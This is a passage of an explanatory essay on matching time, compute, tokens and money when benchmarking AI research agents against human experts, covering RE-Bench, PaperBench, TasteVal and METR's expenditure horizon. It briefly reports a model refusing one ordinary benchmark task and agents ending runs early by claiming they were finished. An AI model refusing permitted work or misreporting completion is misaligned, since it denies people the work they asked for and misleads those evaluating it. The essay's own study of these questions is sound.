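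| 8 | The experts are narrowly ahead |
| 32 | The experts score twice as high as the best agent |

These hours could be split across separate attempts, with only the best result counting. An agent could spend 32 hours on 64 attempts of half an hour or 16 attempts of two hours. For people, 32 hours meant four experts who each worked alone for eight hours. Nobody in the study worked on a task for 32 hours, so the last row of the table does not show what one expert could do in that time.

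The agents led at two hours because they were fast, submitting new solutions more than ten times as often as the experts did. Most of these solutions scored close to zero, but occasionally one was very good, and a person who had spent an hour reading unfamiliar code would struggle to match even one lucky success.

With more time, the experts could build on what they had learned. An agent's score tended to level off within a single attempt, so starting again was often better, but the agent then lost whatever it had worked out. A new attempt also helps only if it beats the best earlier one, which gets harder as the best score rises.

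The averages conceal large differences between tasks. On the kernel task, both models found solutions that beat all nine experts who tried it.

In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (2026), RE-Bench co-author joelbkr writes that the team had expected the agents' scores to stop rising as the number of attempts grew, but they kept rising for as long as the team collected data. He also points out that scores within single attempts levelled off partly because of how the test was set up. The agents could see their scores, so a simple program could have restarted the agent every half hour and kept the best solution. The whole series would then have counted as one long attempt that kept improving.

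The crossing was found in 2024 agents. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR has tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

### Four weeks to replicate a paper

OpenAI found a similar crossover on longer tasks. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. The human baseline came from eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in the field, with three attempts at each of four papers. On the three papers with a full 48 hours of human work, the best human attempts averaged 41.4%, against 26.6% for OpenAI's model o1. The model was ahead at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and people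 overtook it after about 24 hours.

The conditions were only roughly equal. Both sides normally had one Nvidia A10, a less powerful processor than the H100, but the people worked part-time over four weeks and could use ChatGPT and other AI assistants. After the first week, only the best of the three people on each paper continued. Hours when someone's machine ran experiments overnight counted as work, so the 48 hours may include time when the person was asleep.

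joelbkr objects that people had four times as long as the agents. That is true of the benchmark's main tests, which stopped agents after 12 hours. For the comparison with people, though, Starace and colleagues also ran o1 for 36 hours, and it made little use of the extra time.

Most of the models stopped before their 12 hours were up, either because they reported that they had finished or because they had met a problem they could not solve. Starace and colleagues then removed the option to stop and told the agents to work in small steps. The average score of o1 over all 20 papers rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, while that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, which reversed their ranking under the same time limit. An equal time limit therefore does little to guarantee equal conditions if one side stops early or has instructions that don't suit it.

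PaperBench's human comparison is out of date too. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), all the agents compared on one of the 20 papers scored between 45% and 61%. The best average score in 2025 was in the twenties.

### TasteVal: separating judgment from coding

An agent can outscore humans on RE-Bench or PaperBench because it has better ideas or simply because it types faster. Jaffe and Sherburn, who both co-wrote PaperBench, have since designed a comparison that removes the speed advantage. Their paper, *TasteVal* (October 2026), measures what they call experimental research taste, which is how well somebody with a fixed research problem designs experiments and draws conclusions from the results.

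The work is split between a Researcher and a Coder. The Researcher is the person or model under test, who describes each experiment in words but may not write or run its code. The Coder is an AI agent that implements the experiment, runs it on a single H100 and reports the result. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it is not told whether its instructions come from a person or a model.

Two other models check the exchange. One rejects any experiment description that dictates the code or is so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. The other rejects reports in which the Coder reveals hidden test scores or suggests what to try next. A Researcher who is unsure whether an experiment is slow or stuck can ask another model, the Liaison, which can see the Coder's activity.

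TasteVal has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret so that future models cannot learn them in training. They published another task that they had decided not to use. In it, the Researcher chooses 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages, and the score depends on how well a small model trained on the selection predicts good-quality text in each language. All nine languages count equally, but the pool has about 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. The Researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu, how strictly to filter the Chinese, and which of these choices to test with an experiment.

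Each attempt ends after 40 H100 hours or 120 hours of wall-clock time, whichever comes first. Only time the H100 spends computing counts towards the 40 hours, and the Researcher can run only one experiment at a time.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers, each with experience related to their task, and paid each of them to spend 4–16 hours beforehand reading the relevant literature and writing a short review. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline, which is harder to beat than an average would be. The experts directed the same AI Coder as the models did, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

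### The compute multiplier

TasteVal's main result is a ratio of computing time, the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = H100 hours the expert needs to reach a score / H100 hours the model needs to reach the same score

The two sides rarely finish with the same score, so the study compares them at the final score of whichever did worse. The multiplier is the time the expert took to reach that score divided by the time the model took. Suppose the expert finishes 40 hours with a score of 1.0, and the model passes 1.0 after 20 hours and ends at 1.5. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead finishes its 40 hours at 0.6, a score the expert had passed after eight hours, the multiplier is 8/40 = 0.2.

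The weaker side always counts as having used its whole budget, even if its last improvement came earlier. If the expert in the first example had reached 1.0 after 25 hours and then made no progress, the multiplier would still be 40/20 = 2, rather than 25/20 = 1.25. This is somewhat reasonable, since the expert did have 40 hours and got no further. But it moves multipliers away from 1, so good models look better and weak ones look worse.

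Jaffe and Sherburn combine the tasks' multipliers with a geometric mean, so a multiplier of 4 on one task and a quarter on another average to 1. Each model made six attempts per task.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% confidence interval) | Final score, with the expert's as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
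| Best human attempt | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the standard set-up whose multiplier has an interval entirely above 1. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multipliers on them often differ by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 refused to do one task, but its multiplier hardly changed when Jaffe and Sherburn scored everybody on the other seven. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, about thirty times as much.

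The same attempts look less impressive in the last column. Opus 5.5 reached the expert's score in less than half the computing time, but after 40 hours its result was only 14% better, measured from a naive starting solution. Once a model has passed the expert's best score, further improvement doesn't change the compute multiplier, which depends only on how soon the model passed that score.

Progress also looks faster on one measure than on the other. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the final score has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration. Anyone writing a headline about either number should name the measure.

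The figure of 2.30 is an indirect estimate. A comparison with the experts can't distinguish between models that are all far below them or all far above them, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare each model with whichever of three references is closest to it in date: GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0. They convert the results into human units using models that can be measured against two neighbouring references. The multipliers for the newest models therefore come from a comparison with Opus 5.0. Comparing every model directly with the experts gave nearly the same doubling time.

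Unlike in RE-Bench, people showed no sign of catching up with the models. Opus 5.5's multiplier stays between 2.0 and 2.4 if Jaffe and Sherburn cut off all attempts at any point from 10 hours onwards, and they found no clear evidence that experts would overtake the models given more than 40 hours. Recent models make better use of a long time budget. 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts still improved after 30 hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

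### The same tools, used differently

TasteVal gave both sides the same interface, but it suited Opus 5.5 better than the experts. The checking model rejected 5.6 experiment descriptions per attempt from the experts and only 0.5 from Opus 5.5. Three quarters of the experts' rejected descriptions were too vague. The experts were evidently still learning how to brief a machine that does not fill in missing details, because their rejection rate fell by 69% between the first ten H100 hours and the last ten. Rejected experiments used no H100 time, so they did not reduce the experts' computing budget, but they took up working time and probably frustrated the experts.

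All 24 experts asked the Liaison questions, typically 28 per attempt. About two thirds of the models' attempts included questions, and those attempts typically had four. The experts also proposed about 49 experiments per attempt, twice as many as Opus 5.5. The experts usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 tended to combine several training runs in one experiment. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn read closely, the strongest experts began by measuring how much a result varies by chance and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

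The people were better at judging whether a result was real, but the best model needed less computing to match them. A single score for "taste" combines these skills, and a laboratory that wanted reliable findings more than a high score might care most about the ability to judge whether a result is real.

The division between Researcher and Coder could also hold back someone who thinks best while looking at the code. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by letting Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it only directed the Coder, so the division made no measurable difference to that model, but the test did not include people. An expert who writes the code may notice a bug or an odd pattern in the data that never reaches a report, but would also spend many hours programming.

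### Tokens nobody counted

TasteVal limits the computing used for experiments but not the computing a model uses for reasoning. The model runs on its provider's processors, and a Researcher may generate any number of tokens within the 120 hours.

Jaffe and Sherburn found that the result depended on reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before acting. They ran Claude Opus 5.0 at several effort levels, always with the same 40 H100 hours, and its multiplier was 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the maximum. The experts clearly beat it at low effort, but it was probably a little ahead of them at maximum effort.

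Another test forced Opus 5.0 to keep thinking after it started an experiment, until the experiment finished or the model had produced 200,000 tokens, about 150,000 words. The model began to write down predictions before seeing results, set conditions for abandoning an experiment and search the literature more widely. Its multiplier was 1.38 times as high as at ordinary maximum effort, and this setup cost 53% more, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

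Leaving tokens out of the budget is defensible, because the study does not count people's thinking either. An expert may go for a walk and come back with a better idea without using any of the budget. If the study is meant to test thinking, limiting it would defeat the purpose.

But a company can buy a model more tokens, while an expert has only so many good hours in a day. TasteVal also didn't count tokens, even though they cost more than the H100 hours it did count. At the study's price of $2.50 an hour, 40 H100 hours cost $100, so most of the $282 for an attempt by Opus 5.5 paid for tokens, including those used by the Coder and the other helper models.

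In bigger experiments, hardware costs more than tokens. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which Opus 5.5 used about $2 of tokens and four H100s that would have cost about $520 to rent. A study of such tasks can leave tokens out of the budget with little harm. Where tokens are a large part of the cost, a study should at least report results at several levels of effort, as TasteVal does for one model.

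### Nights, idle machines and wasted runs

The effect of a limit on hours also depends on which hours count. Suppose an agent and a person both run one-hour experiments on one H100. The agent needs two minutes between experiments to read the result and start the next. The person needs half an hour, works from nine to five, and keeps one experiment running after leaving for the day.

If the agent and the person both start at nine on Monday morning and stop 40 hours later, the agent completes 38 experiments and the person 12. If each gets 40 hours of computing time instead, each completes 40 experiments, but the agent finishes in under two days and the person needs seven working days. Under the first rule, the difference in output comes mostly from the person's need to sleep. The second rule removes the effect of sleep, but it also leaves out a real advantage of using the agent, which is that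 a laboratory would get its results sooner.

TasteVal follows the second rule, with the 120-hour limit as a backup that no expert reached. The median expert worked 67 hours on a task, and the median model attempt took 48 hours from start to finish. If the limit were 120 hours of elapsed time, or five days, the median expert would have had to work more than 13 hours a day, so for people it presumably applied to hours worked. If so, the 67 hours are working time and the 48 hours are elapsed time, and their ratio does not show how much sooner a model would deliver a result. An expert on a normal schedule would take well over a week and a half to work 67 hours.

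Another weakness of counting only the time when a processor is busy is that a busy processor may be doing nothing useful. In the $520 task from ComputeWise, Opus 5.5 had to decide which of nine optimisers (procedures that adjust a model during training) to adopt, based on whether each was fast enough and reached a low enough error. Results within half an hour showed that eight would fail. A careful engineer would have stopped those eight and had the answer after 4 hours. Opus 5.5 ran all 50 available training runs to the end and gave the right answer after 19 hours, with its processors busy 93% of the time.

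Pakhomov and colleagues found that, across eight models and nine tasks, 52% of processor time went to work the answer needed, 22% went to work it didn't need, and 26% went unused. They chose the tasks because agents wasted time on them, so these shares do not describe research in general. People also waste computing time. In a 2019 study of a company's computing cluster, which Pakhomov and colleagues cite, successful jobs used an average of 62% of their processor time after coming within 0.1% of their best result.

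TasteVal's method would count the unneeded 22% against an agent but not the idle 26%. A company that rents the machines by the hour pays for both, so Pakhomov and colleagues measure the wall-clock time to a correct answer.

Good engineering can keep processors from sitting idle while they wait for an agent. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents spent 104 hours improving pretrained language models, and such waiting took up less than 1% of the processor hours. The processors were still computing for only about 75% of the available hours, because a job can hold a processor without using it all the time. Two studies that both report "100 H100 hours" may therefore have used quite different amounts of computing if one counts hours rented and the other counts hours in use.

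### One machine for ten hours or ten machines for one

A total such as ten H100 hours also doesn't show whether the experiments ran one after another (serial compute) or several at once (parallel compute).

Suppose a researcher wants to find the highest learning rate at which a training run stays stable. The learning rate sets how much the model changes at each step. Each experiment takes an hour and shows whether one value is too high. With one machine for ten hours, the researcher can halve the range each hour by testing its midpoint, which narrows it by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. With ten machines for one hour, the best plan is to test ten evenly spaced values, which narrows the range by a factor of only 11. Five machines for two hours can narrow it by a factor of 6 × 6, or 36.

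All three plans use ten H100 hours. If the researcher were instead testing ten ideas whose results had no bearing on one another, all three plans would produce the same answers, and using ten machines would only produce them sooner.

TasteVal allows one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means the model reaches the expert's score in half the time on the same machine. This doesn't imply that the model could reach that score in the same time as the expert with half as many machines. Large AI laboratories run many experiments at once, and Jaffe and Sherburn think models are probably improving faster at using parallel compute than serial compute.

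As of early 2026, running more experiments at once could make agents perform worse. *ResearchGym* (2026) reports a test in which agents could launch several training runs together and check on them later. The agents spent their time dealing with coordination failures and got worse results than when they ran experiments one at a time. In one trial, an agent started three jobs whose logs stayed empty, and it scored zero. When Pakhomov and colleagues gave their agents a job scheduler, the share of processor time spent on unneeded work rose from 21% to 25%.

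RE-Bench's total hours mix serial and parallel compute. An agent that divides 32 hours into 64 half-hour attempts can finish in 30 minutes if the laboratory has 64 such machines to run them all at once. Four experts working at the same time need eight hours to use the same total. Neither side could learn from earlier attempts, but each expert could learn for eight hours within an attempt, while the agent had only half an hour. This may partly explain why the experts were ahead at 32 hours.

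### Which compute to match

No single count of hours is right for every comparison, but for a particular claim the choice is usually fairly clear.

| Claim | Compute to match | What to report as well |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses better experiments than people | H100 hours in use, one experiment at a time, with the same assistant writing the code | Tokens, with results at several levels of effort |
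| The agent delivers an answer sooner | The same machines, held from the start until a correct answer, with nights and weekends included | Hours the people actually worked |
| The agent makes better use of a large cluster | The same number of machines for the same wall-clock time, with parallel experiments allowed on both sides | Idle time and unneeded runs |
| Agents cannot yet automate this work | No equal limit: the agent gets as much as the laboratory could realistically give it | The agent's score at each budget, to see whether it is still rising |

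TasteVal supports the first claim for problems that fit on one H100 and can be scored quickly and reliably. It supports the second only indirectly, because it counted time differently for people and models, and it doesn't support the third.

The fourth row is the claim for which Wijk and colleagues built RE-Bench, and equal conditions suit it worst. A company that wants to show that its model is still below a safety threshold benefits from any limit on the agent that is stricter than in real use. Two hours on one machine may be such a limit, as may allowing the agent only one attempt because the person had only one. For this claim, the people should have good working conditions, and the agent should get more machines, attempts and tokens until its score stops improving or the laboratory can't afford to continue.

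joelbkr goes further and argues that hours and numbers of attempts are often the wrong things to match even for ordinary claims. Anyone interested in economic decisions or in the automation of research should, in his view, compare the full cost of the agent with the full cost of the people, and he expects agents to look considerably better on that basis.

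## The view that both sides should get the same money

A laboratory that wants a faster training method can pay researchers to look for one or pay for an agent's tokens and processors. In July 2026 METR argued that a comparison should therefore count salaries, tokens and experiments together in dollars. Counting hours doesn't work because an hour of an expert's time costs far more than an hour on an H100. Experiments have to be included because they are a substantial part of research costs at the leading AI companies.

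METR also wanted to fix two weaknesses of its best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Each attempt is scored as a pass or a fail, so a near miss scores the same as an empty file. The measure also doesn't fully specify how much the agent may spend. That mattered little when agents stopped improving long before they cost as much as a person, but some now keep improving beyond that point.

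### Where the two curves cross

The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent's improvement equals what people would achieve for the same money. On a graph of improvement against money spent, the line for people climbs steadily from zero. The agent's curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens, as agents' scores did on RE-Bench, until the line for people crosses it at the expenditure horizon. The agent is the better buy only at budgets below that point.

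In an invented example, people make a program 1% faster for every $2,500 spent on them. The agent can find improvements worth 2% at most, and its gain after spending x dollars is

agent's gain = 2% × (1 − e^(−x/1,000))

| Money spent | Gain from people | Gain from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.20% | 0.79% |
| $1,000 | 0.40% | 1.26% |
| $2,000 | 0.80% | 1.73% |
| $5,000 | 2.00% | 1.99% |
| $10,000 | 4.00% | 2.00% |

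The curves cross just below $5,000, so that is the agent's expenditure horizon. Spending $5,000 on this agent would still be a mistake, because the last $3,000 adds only a quarter of a percentage point, while the same $3,000 spent on people would add 1.2 points.

### The cost saving

METR proposes a second measure, the cost saving, which allows for switching from the agent to people at the right moment. The laboratory should switch when the next dollar would buy as much improvement from people as from the agent. In the example this happens at $1,609, when the agent has gained 1.6%. People would have cost $4,000 for the same gain, so

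cost saving = $4,000 − $1,609 = $2,391

A laboratory with $10,000 could spend $1,609 on the agent and the rest on people, for a total gain of about 5%, compared with 4% from people alone. This assumes that people can still find improvements at the same rate after the agent has found the easy ones.

The cost saving is closer to the agent's economic value, but METR prefers the expenditure horizon because it is easier to explain and to estimate. Finding the switching point means measuring the slope of a noisy curve, which takes more data than measuring its height. The two measures are about the same if an agent finds nearly everything it can almost at once.

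In the example, the agent receives 16% of the $10,000 and produces about a third of the gain. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026), a draft note, argues that this pattern is likely in general. The faster the returns on agents diminish, the sooner a sensible buyer stops spending on them, and the higher the average value of each dollar spent. A laboratory that spends little on agents may therefore still gain a lot from them.

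### What people charge for 1%

METR tried out the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors set 82 successive records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. The contest is a small-scale version of real AI research, and some of its results have been used elsewhere. For example, Muon, a training method developed in the speedrun, was later used to train the much larger model Kimi K2.

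Nobody had kept a full log of the hours behind these improvements, so METR estimated them in two ways. It asked two prolific contributors about six of their records, which had taken them 142 hours and brought a total gain of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. Most of that time had gone into ideas that failed. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from the code and related discussion. The model's estimates came to 10 hours per 1%, but for the six records in the interviews they were 37% too low in total. Correcting for this gave 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, which corresponds to a salary of $300,000, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

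This figure is rough, since the uncertainty in the correction alone gives a range of 11 to 26 hours per 1%. The model's estimates were also only weakly related to what the contributors remembered. For one record, it estimated about 7 hours when the contributor had spent 40. The figure also understates the cost of the human work because it leaves several things out. One of the two contributors spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas, which would add 28 hours to each of his 18 records. That is more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. The figure also excludes the research papers behind some of the ideas. METR ignored the contributors' computing costs too, but this matters much less, since each of the two used only $3,000–4,000 of computing across all their records.

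The cost of a gain also depends on how much existing work is left to copy. In a history of the first 77 records, METR (2026) found that ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries had made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times as fast, and newly invented ideas 1.6 times as fast. In the early months, when contributors were mostly catching up with published research, a 1% gain cost only about $200. The $2,500 figure comes from the period since January 2025, when training time fell by 57% in many small steps. The cost of a 1% gain stayed stable over that period, although one would expect improvements to get harder to find.

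### Six agents and their budgets

METR then ran six models as agents, starting from record 78, which had brought the training time to 85.56 seconds in March 2026. Each run could cost up to $10,000 over five days. The agents had constant access to four machines with eight H100s each, and experiments on them made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs.

Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tests hundreds of variants will find some that only look faster. METR therefore reran every solution that claimed progress at least 40 times. The gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their expenditure horizons are zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the largest real gain, about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%.

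At the assumed wage, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work. People had put about 1,650 hours, worth $250,000, into the whole speedrun. METR concluded that agents working alone had so far done little to advance it.

Some of the real gains were also of little use. The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted about 70% of them, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads the training data. One rejected change stopped training part of the network once its error came within about 0.001 of the target, which saves time in the contest but is too closely fitted to that target. The maintainer described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs", which would help little with other models.

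### Why agents stall

The idea of the expenditure horizon comes partly from a model by Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples, while a robot picks faster but reaches only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is

apples remaining = λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

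Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples per dollar. The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick. If the laboratory spends nothing on people, the second term never shrinks, however much it spends on agents.

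This explains why a laboratory can't double its gain by running an agent twice. The second run looks for the same low apples as the first and finds fewer of them. The best plan is to pay for the agent first and switch to people when

x_A = (1/r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H)]

Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples and picks them ten times as fast per dollar as people do. The logarithm is then ln(0.3 × 9 / 0.7) = 1.35, so e^(−1.35), or 26%, of the low apples are left at the switch. The laboratory should stop paying for the agent once the agent has picked about three quarters of the apples it can reach.

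The model also predicts that an agent's horizon depends on who has worked on the code before. People pick high and low apples alike, so code that only people have improved still has the usual proportion of low apples. Code that another agent has improved has few low apples left, so the next agent will look weak on it. The contest's history credits four records before record 78 partly to AI systems, so record 78 already included some work by agents. METR's horizons are therefore probably somewhat too short.

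Cunningham and Shetty support the model with cases in which agents made many real but shallow improvements. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on improving the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together shortened training by roughly 11%. But the model assumes that human discoveries never create new low apples, although a new training method usually comes with new settings for an agent to tune. It also leaves out work people do with AI assistance.

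### Newer models, and curves that may never cross

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* pointed out that the six runs did not include Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody appears to have published an expenditure horizon for these models or any later ones. The nearest evidence comes from Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a study published in August 2026 by a company that sells AI computing. It tested 18 models on a separate track of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents had no internet access and started from a version that needed 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives the results, including these four:

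| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps reached | Length of run in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 |

Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the next week or so. Its returns diminished sharply, as the apple-picking model predicts, but it had not stalled. It also got much closer to the human record than Opus 4.8, the best of the models METR priced, so its expenditure horizon is probably longer than $3,300. But these results are noisy. Prime Intellect found that two runs of the same model typically ended up about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, which is more than the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point. Prime Intellect also usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one, whereas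 METR reported a single run for each.

The dollar value of Fable 5's result is uncertain. The model cut the number of steps by 17%. METR estimates that a 1% gain took people about two hours if they borrowed the idea and about 16 if they invented it. At $150 an hour, a 17% gain would cost about $5,000 with borrowed ideas and $41,000 with original ones. Fable 5 had eight H200s, a newer version of the H100, for 8.7 days, which comes to about $5,000 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, before paying for tokens. It therefore at best broke even compared with people borrowing ideas, or cost a fraction of what people inventing their own would have charged. Prime Intellect saw no fundamentally new method in any run, which favours the comparison with borrowed ideas. The calculation is rough, because a 1% cut in steps isn't the same as a 1% cut in training time.

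On some tasks the curves may no longer cross. In TasteVal, for example, Opus 5.5 stayed ahead of the experts at about a thirtieth of the cost. An agent that is ahead at every budget has no expenditure horizon. METR expects this to happen eventually, and notes that if it happened across all of frontier AI research, that research would count as automated under many companies' definitions. Evaluators could then measure agents' cost in dollars per 1% gain, as METR did for people. Until then, a study in which the curves do not cross can only report that the horizon is above the largest budget it tested.

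### How much the result depends on prices

METR recalculated the two best models' horizons with a lower and a higher price for human work. At the crossing, people and the agent have made the same gain, so dividing the horizon by the price of human work gives the size of that gain.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain at that point | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain at that point |
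|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

If people cost ten times as much, Opus 4.8's horizon becomes 120 times as long. METR argues that the measure is still useful because the ranking of the models and the size of the gain should change much less than the dollar figure. This is true if people cost at least $2,500 per 1%, but at $1,000, GPT-5.5 moves ahead of Opus 4.8 and both gains nearly disappear. Since METR's omissions make people look too cheap, the higher prices are more plausible than the lowest one. The gain of 1–1.5% is therefore the most reliable finding, and the $3,300 horizon is much less certain.

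The same figures show what would happen if tokens and experiments cost a quarter as much. The curves would cross at a quarter of the horizon in the bottom row, which for Opus 4.8 is $3,600. That is hardly more than $3,300, because the agent's curve is almost flat by then. METR admits that its agents probably wasted many experiments, but a less wasteful set-up would barely have changed their horizons. It would have increased the cost saving instead, by producing the same gains for less money.

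Prices also depend on who is paying. In Prime Intellect's earlier experiment, *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents used about 14,000 H200 hours, and the better one beat the existing human record by 60 steps, or 2%. At $3 an hour, the processors would have cost about $42,000. But the company ran the agents on machines that would otherwise have stood idle, so its extra cost was probably small. If a study publishes hours, tokens and processor time along with the dollar total, readers can recalculate the cost at their own prices.

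### What a dollar comparison can hide

The straight line for people is an average, and it can mislead when progress comes in occasional large gains. Muon alone cut the speedrun's training time by 21%. Suppose people make one 10% gain for every $25,000 on average and nothing in between. This averages 1% per $2,500, but a laboratory that spent $3,300 on people would see no gain almost nine times out of ten. An agent that reliably gained 1.3% for the same $3,300 would beat people in most trials, even though the two are equal on average. METR chose the speedrun partly because its recent progress had been fairly regular.

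A model's training data may also have included the answers. METR first started some agents from record 12, set in November 2024, and Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements", beginning with one from record 14. METR left these runs out of its results. There was no sign that any model had been trained on records after number 78, so starting from a later record avoids this problem, but later code also contains more work by agents, which makes new agents look weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train their models on the contest. If they do, the results overstate what the models could do on an unfamiliar problem.

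Giving both sides the same money also doesn't account for differences in calendar time. At METR's rate, a gain of 1.5% takes one person 24 hours of work, or three working days, while the agents' runs lasted up to five days. On other tasks the agent would finish first. A company about to start an expensive training run might pay twice as much to have the improvement before the run begins. METR suggests evaluators could calculate a similar horizon in calendar time, provided they fix the budget for everything else or convert it to dollars.

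The expenditure horizon also leaves out people and agents working together, which is the most common way of using AI in research. METR expects that researchers who choose well when to use an agent would do better at every budget than people or agents alone, though it notes evidence that AI assistance can also make people's results worse. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes METR's later pilot of a new method for measuring such joint work. Participants had eight hours to speed up a training script with the help of either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight. The pilot compared the two assistants by the human hours they saved, so it doesn't show how much either adds to what people can do without AI.

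## The view that AI should be compared with current research practice

A third view of fairness is that evaluators should compare an agent with what researchers achieve under their usual working conditions, much as a pragmatic drug trial compares a new treatment with the best one doctors already prescribe. Most researchers now use AI tools and published code and belong to a group that shares machines and ideas, and few work alone from an empty file under a time limit.

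The case for this view rests on the choice a research director faces. If an agent beats people without AI assistants but loses to people with them, the director should keep the task with staff who use assistants, even if the comparison with unassisted people was fair.

The drawback is that the evaluator controls much less. Nobody sets how many hours researchers work or which machines they use, and current practice changes every few months. Evaluators have represented current practice with published results, AI-assisted researchers and the past record of a whole laboratory, each of which has weaknesses.

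### Published results

Published results are an inexpensive point of comparison because people have already done the work. The benchmark MLE-bench, for example, uses past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. An agent earns a medal if its score would have won one on the competition's leaderboard.

An AI agent judged by Kaggle medals is compared with real people who were trying to win, but a medal's value depends on who entered. Kaggle gives bronze to the top 40% in competitions with fewer than 250 teams, and only to the top 10% in those with 1,000 or more. Entrants include beginners as well as professionals. They typically had weeks or months, and nobody recorded how many hours they worked.

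*ResearchGym* sets a harder target. It uses five papers, chosen from 1,387 that leading conferences had singled out in 2025. It removes each paper's new method from the code but keeps the data, the scoring scripts and the older methods that the paper set out to beat. The agent has to invent its own method. The older methods' scores serve as the floor and the paper's score as a "soft upper bound", soft because a better method may exist. *ResearchGym* also tested each withheld method in its own set-up and came close to the published scores, so the target was reachable there.

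An agent running on GPT-5 made three attempts at each of the five problems. Only one of the 15 attempts beat the older methods, but that one also beat the paper's result. GPT-5 is a 2025 model that did far worse than the newest models in TasteVal, so current agents would probably succeed much more often.

*ResearchGym* reports the agent's score divided by the paper's, which can overstate the agent's contribution. Suppose the best older method scores 80 and the paper's method scores 84. An agent that submits the older method unchanged has contributed nothing, but it gets 80/84, or 95% of the researchers' score. On RE-Bench's scale, which counts only improvement, it would get 0.

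### The work behind a published score

The five papers may have taken months of work. The agent had at most 24 hours on one processor and a budget of roughly $10–20 for its language model. Losing under those conditions is weak evidence about an agent's ability, but winning is good evidence that it can do the work cheaply.

Journals and conferences also mostly publish ideas that worked. Suppose 30 research groups each try one idea on the same problem, and only the two that succeed publish papers. The groups' success rate is one in 15, the same as the GPT-5 agent's in *ResearchGym*, but a benchmark built from the two papers counts the humans as having succeeded every time. The same selection affects contest records such as those in the NanoGPT speedrun, where most of the hours reported in METR's interviews went into ideas that failed.

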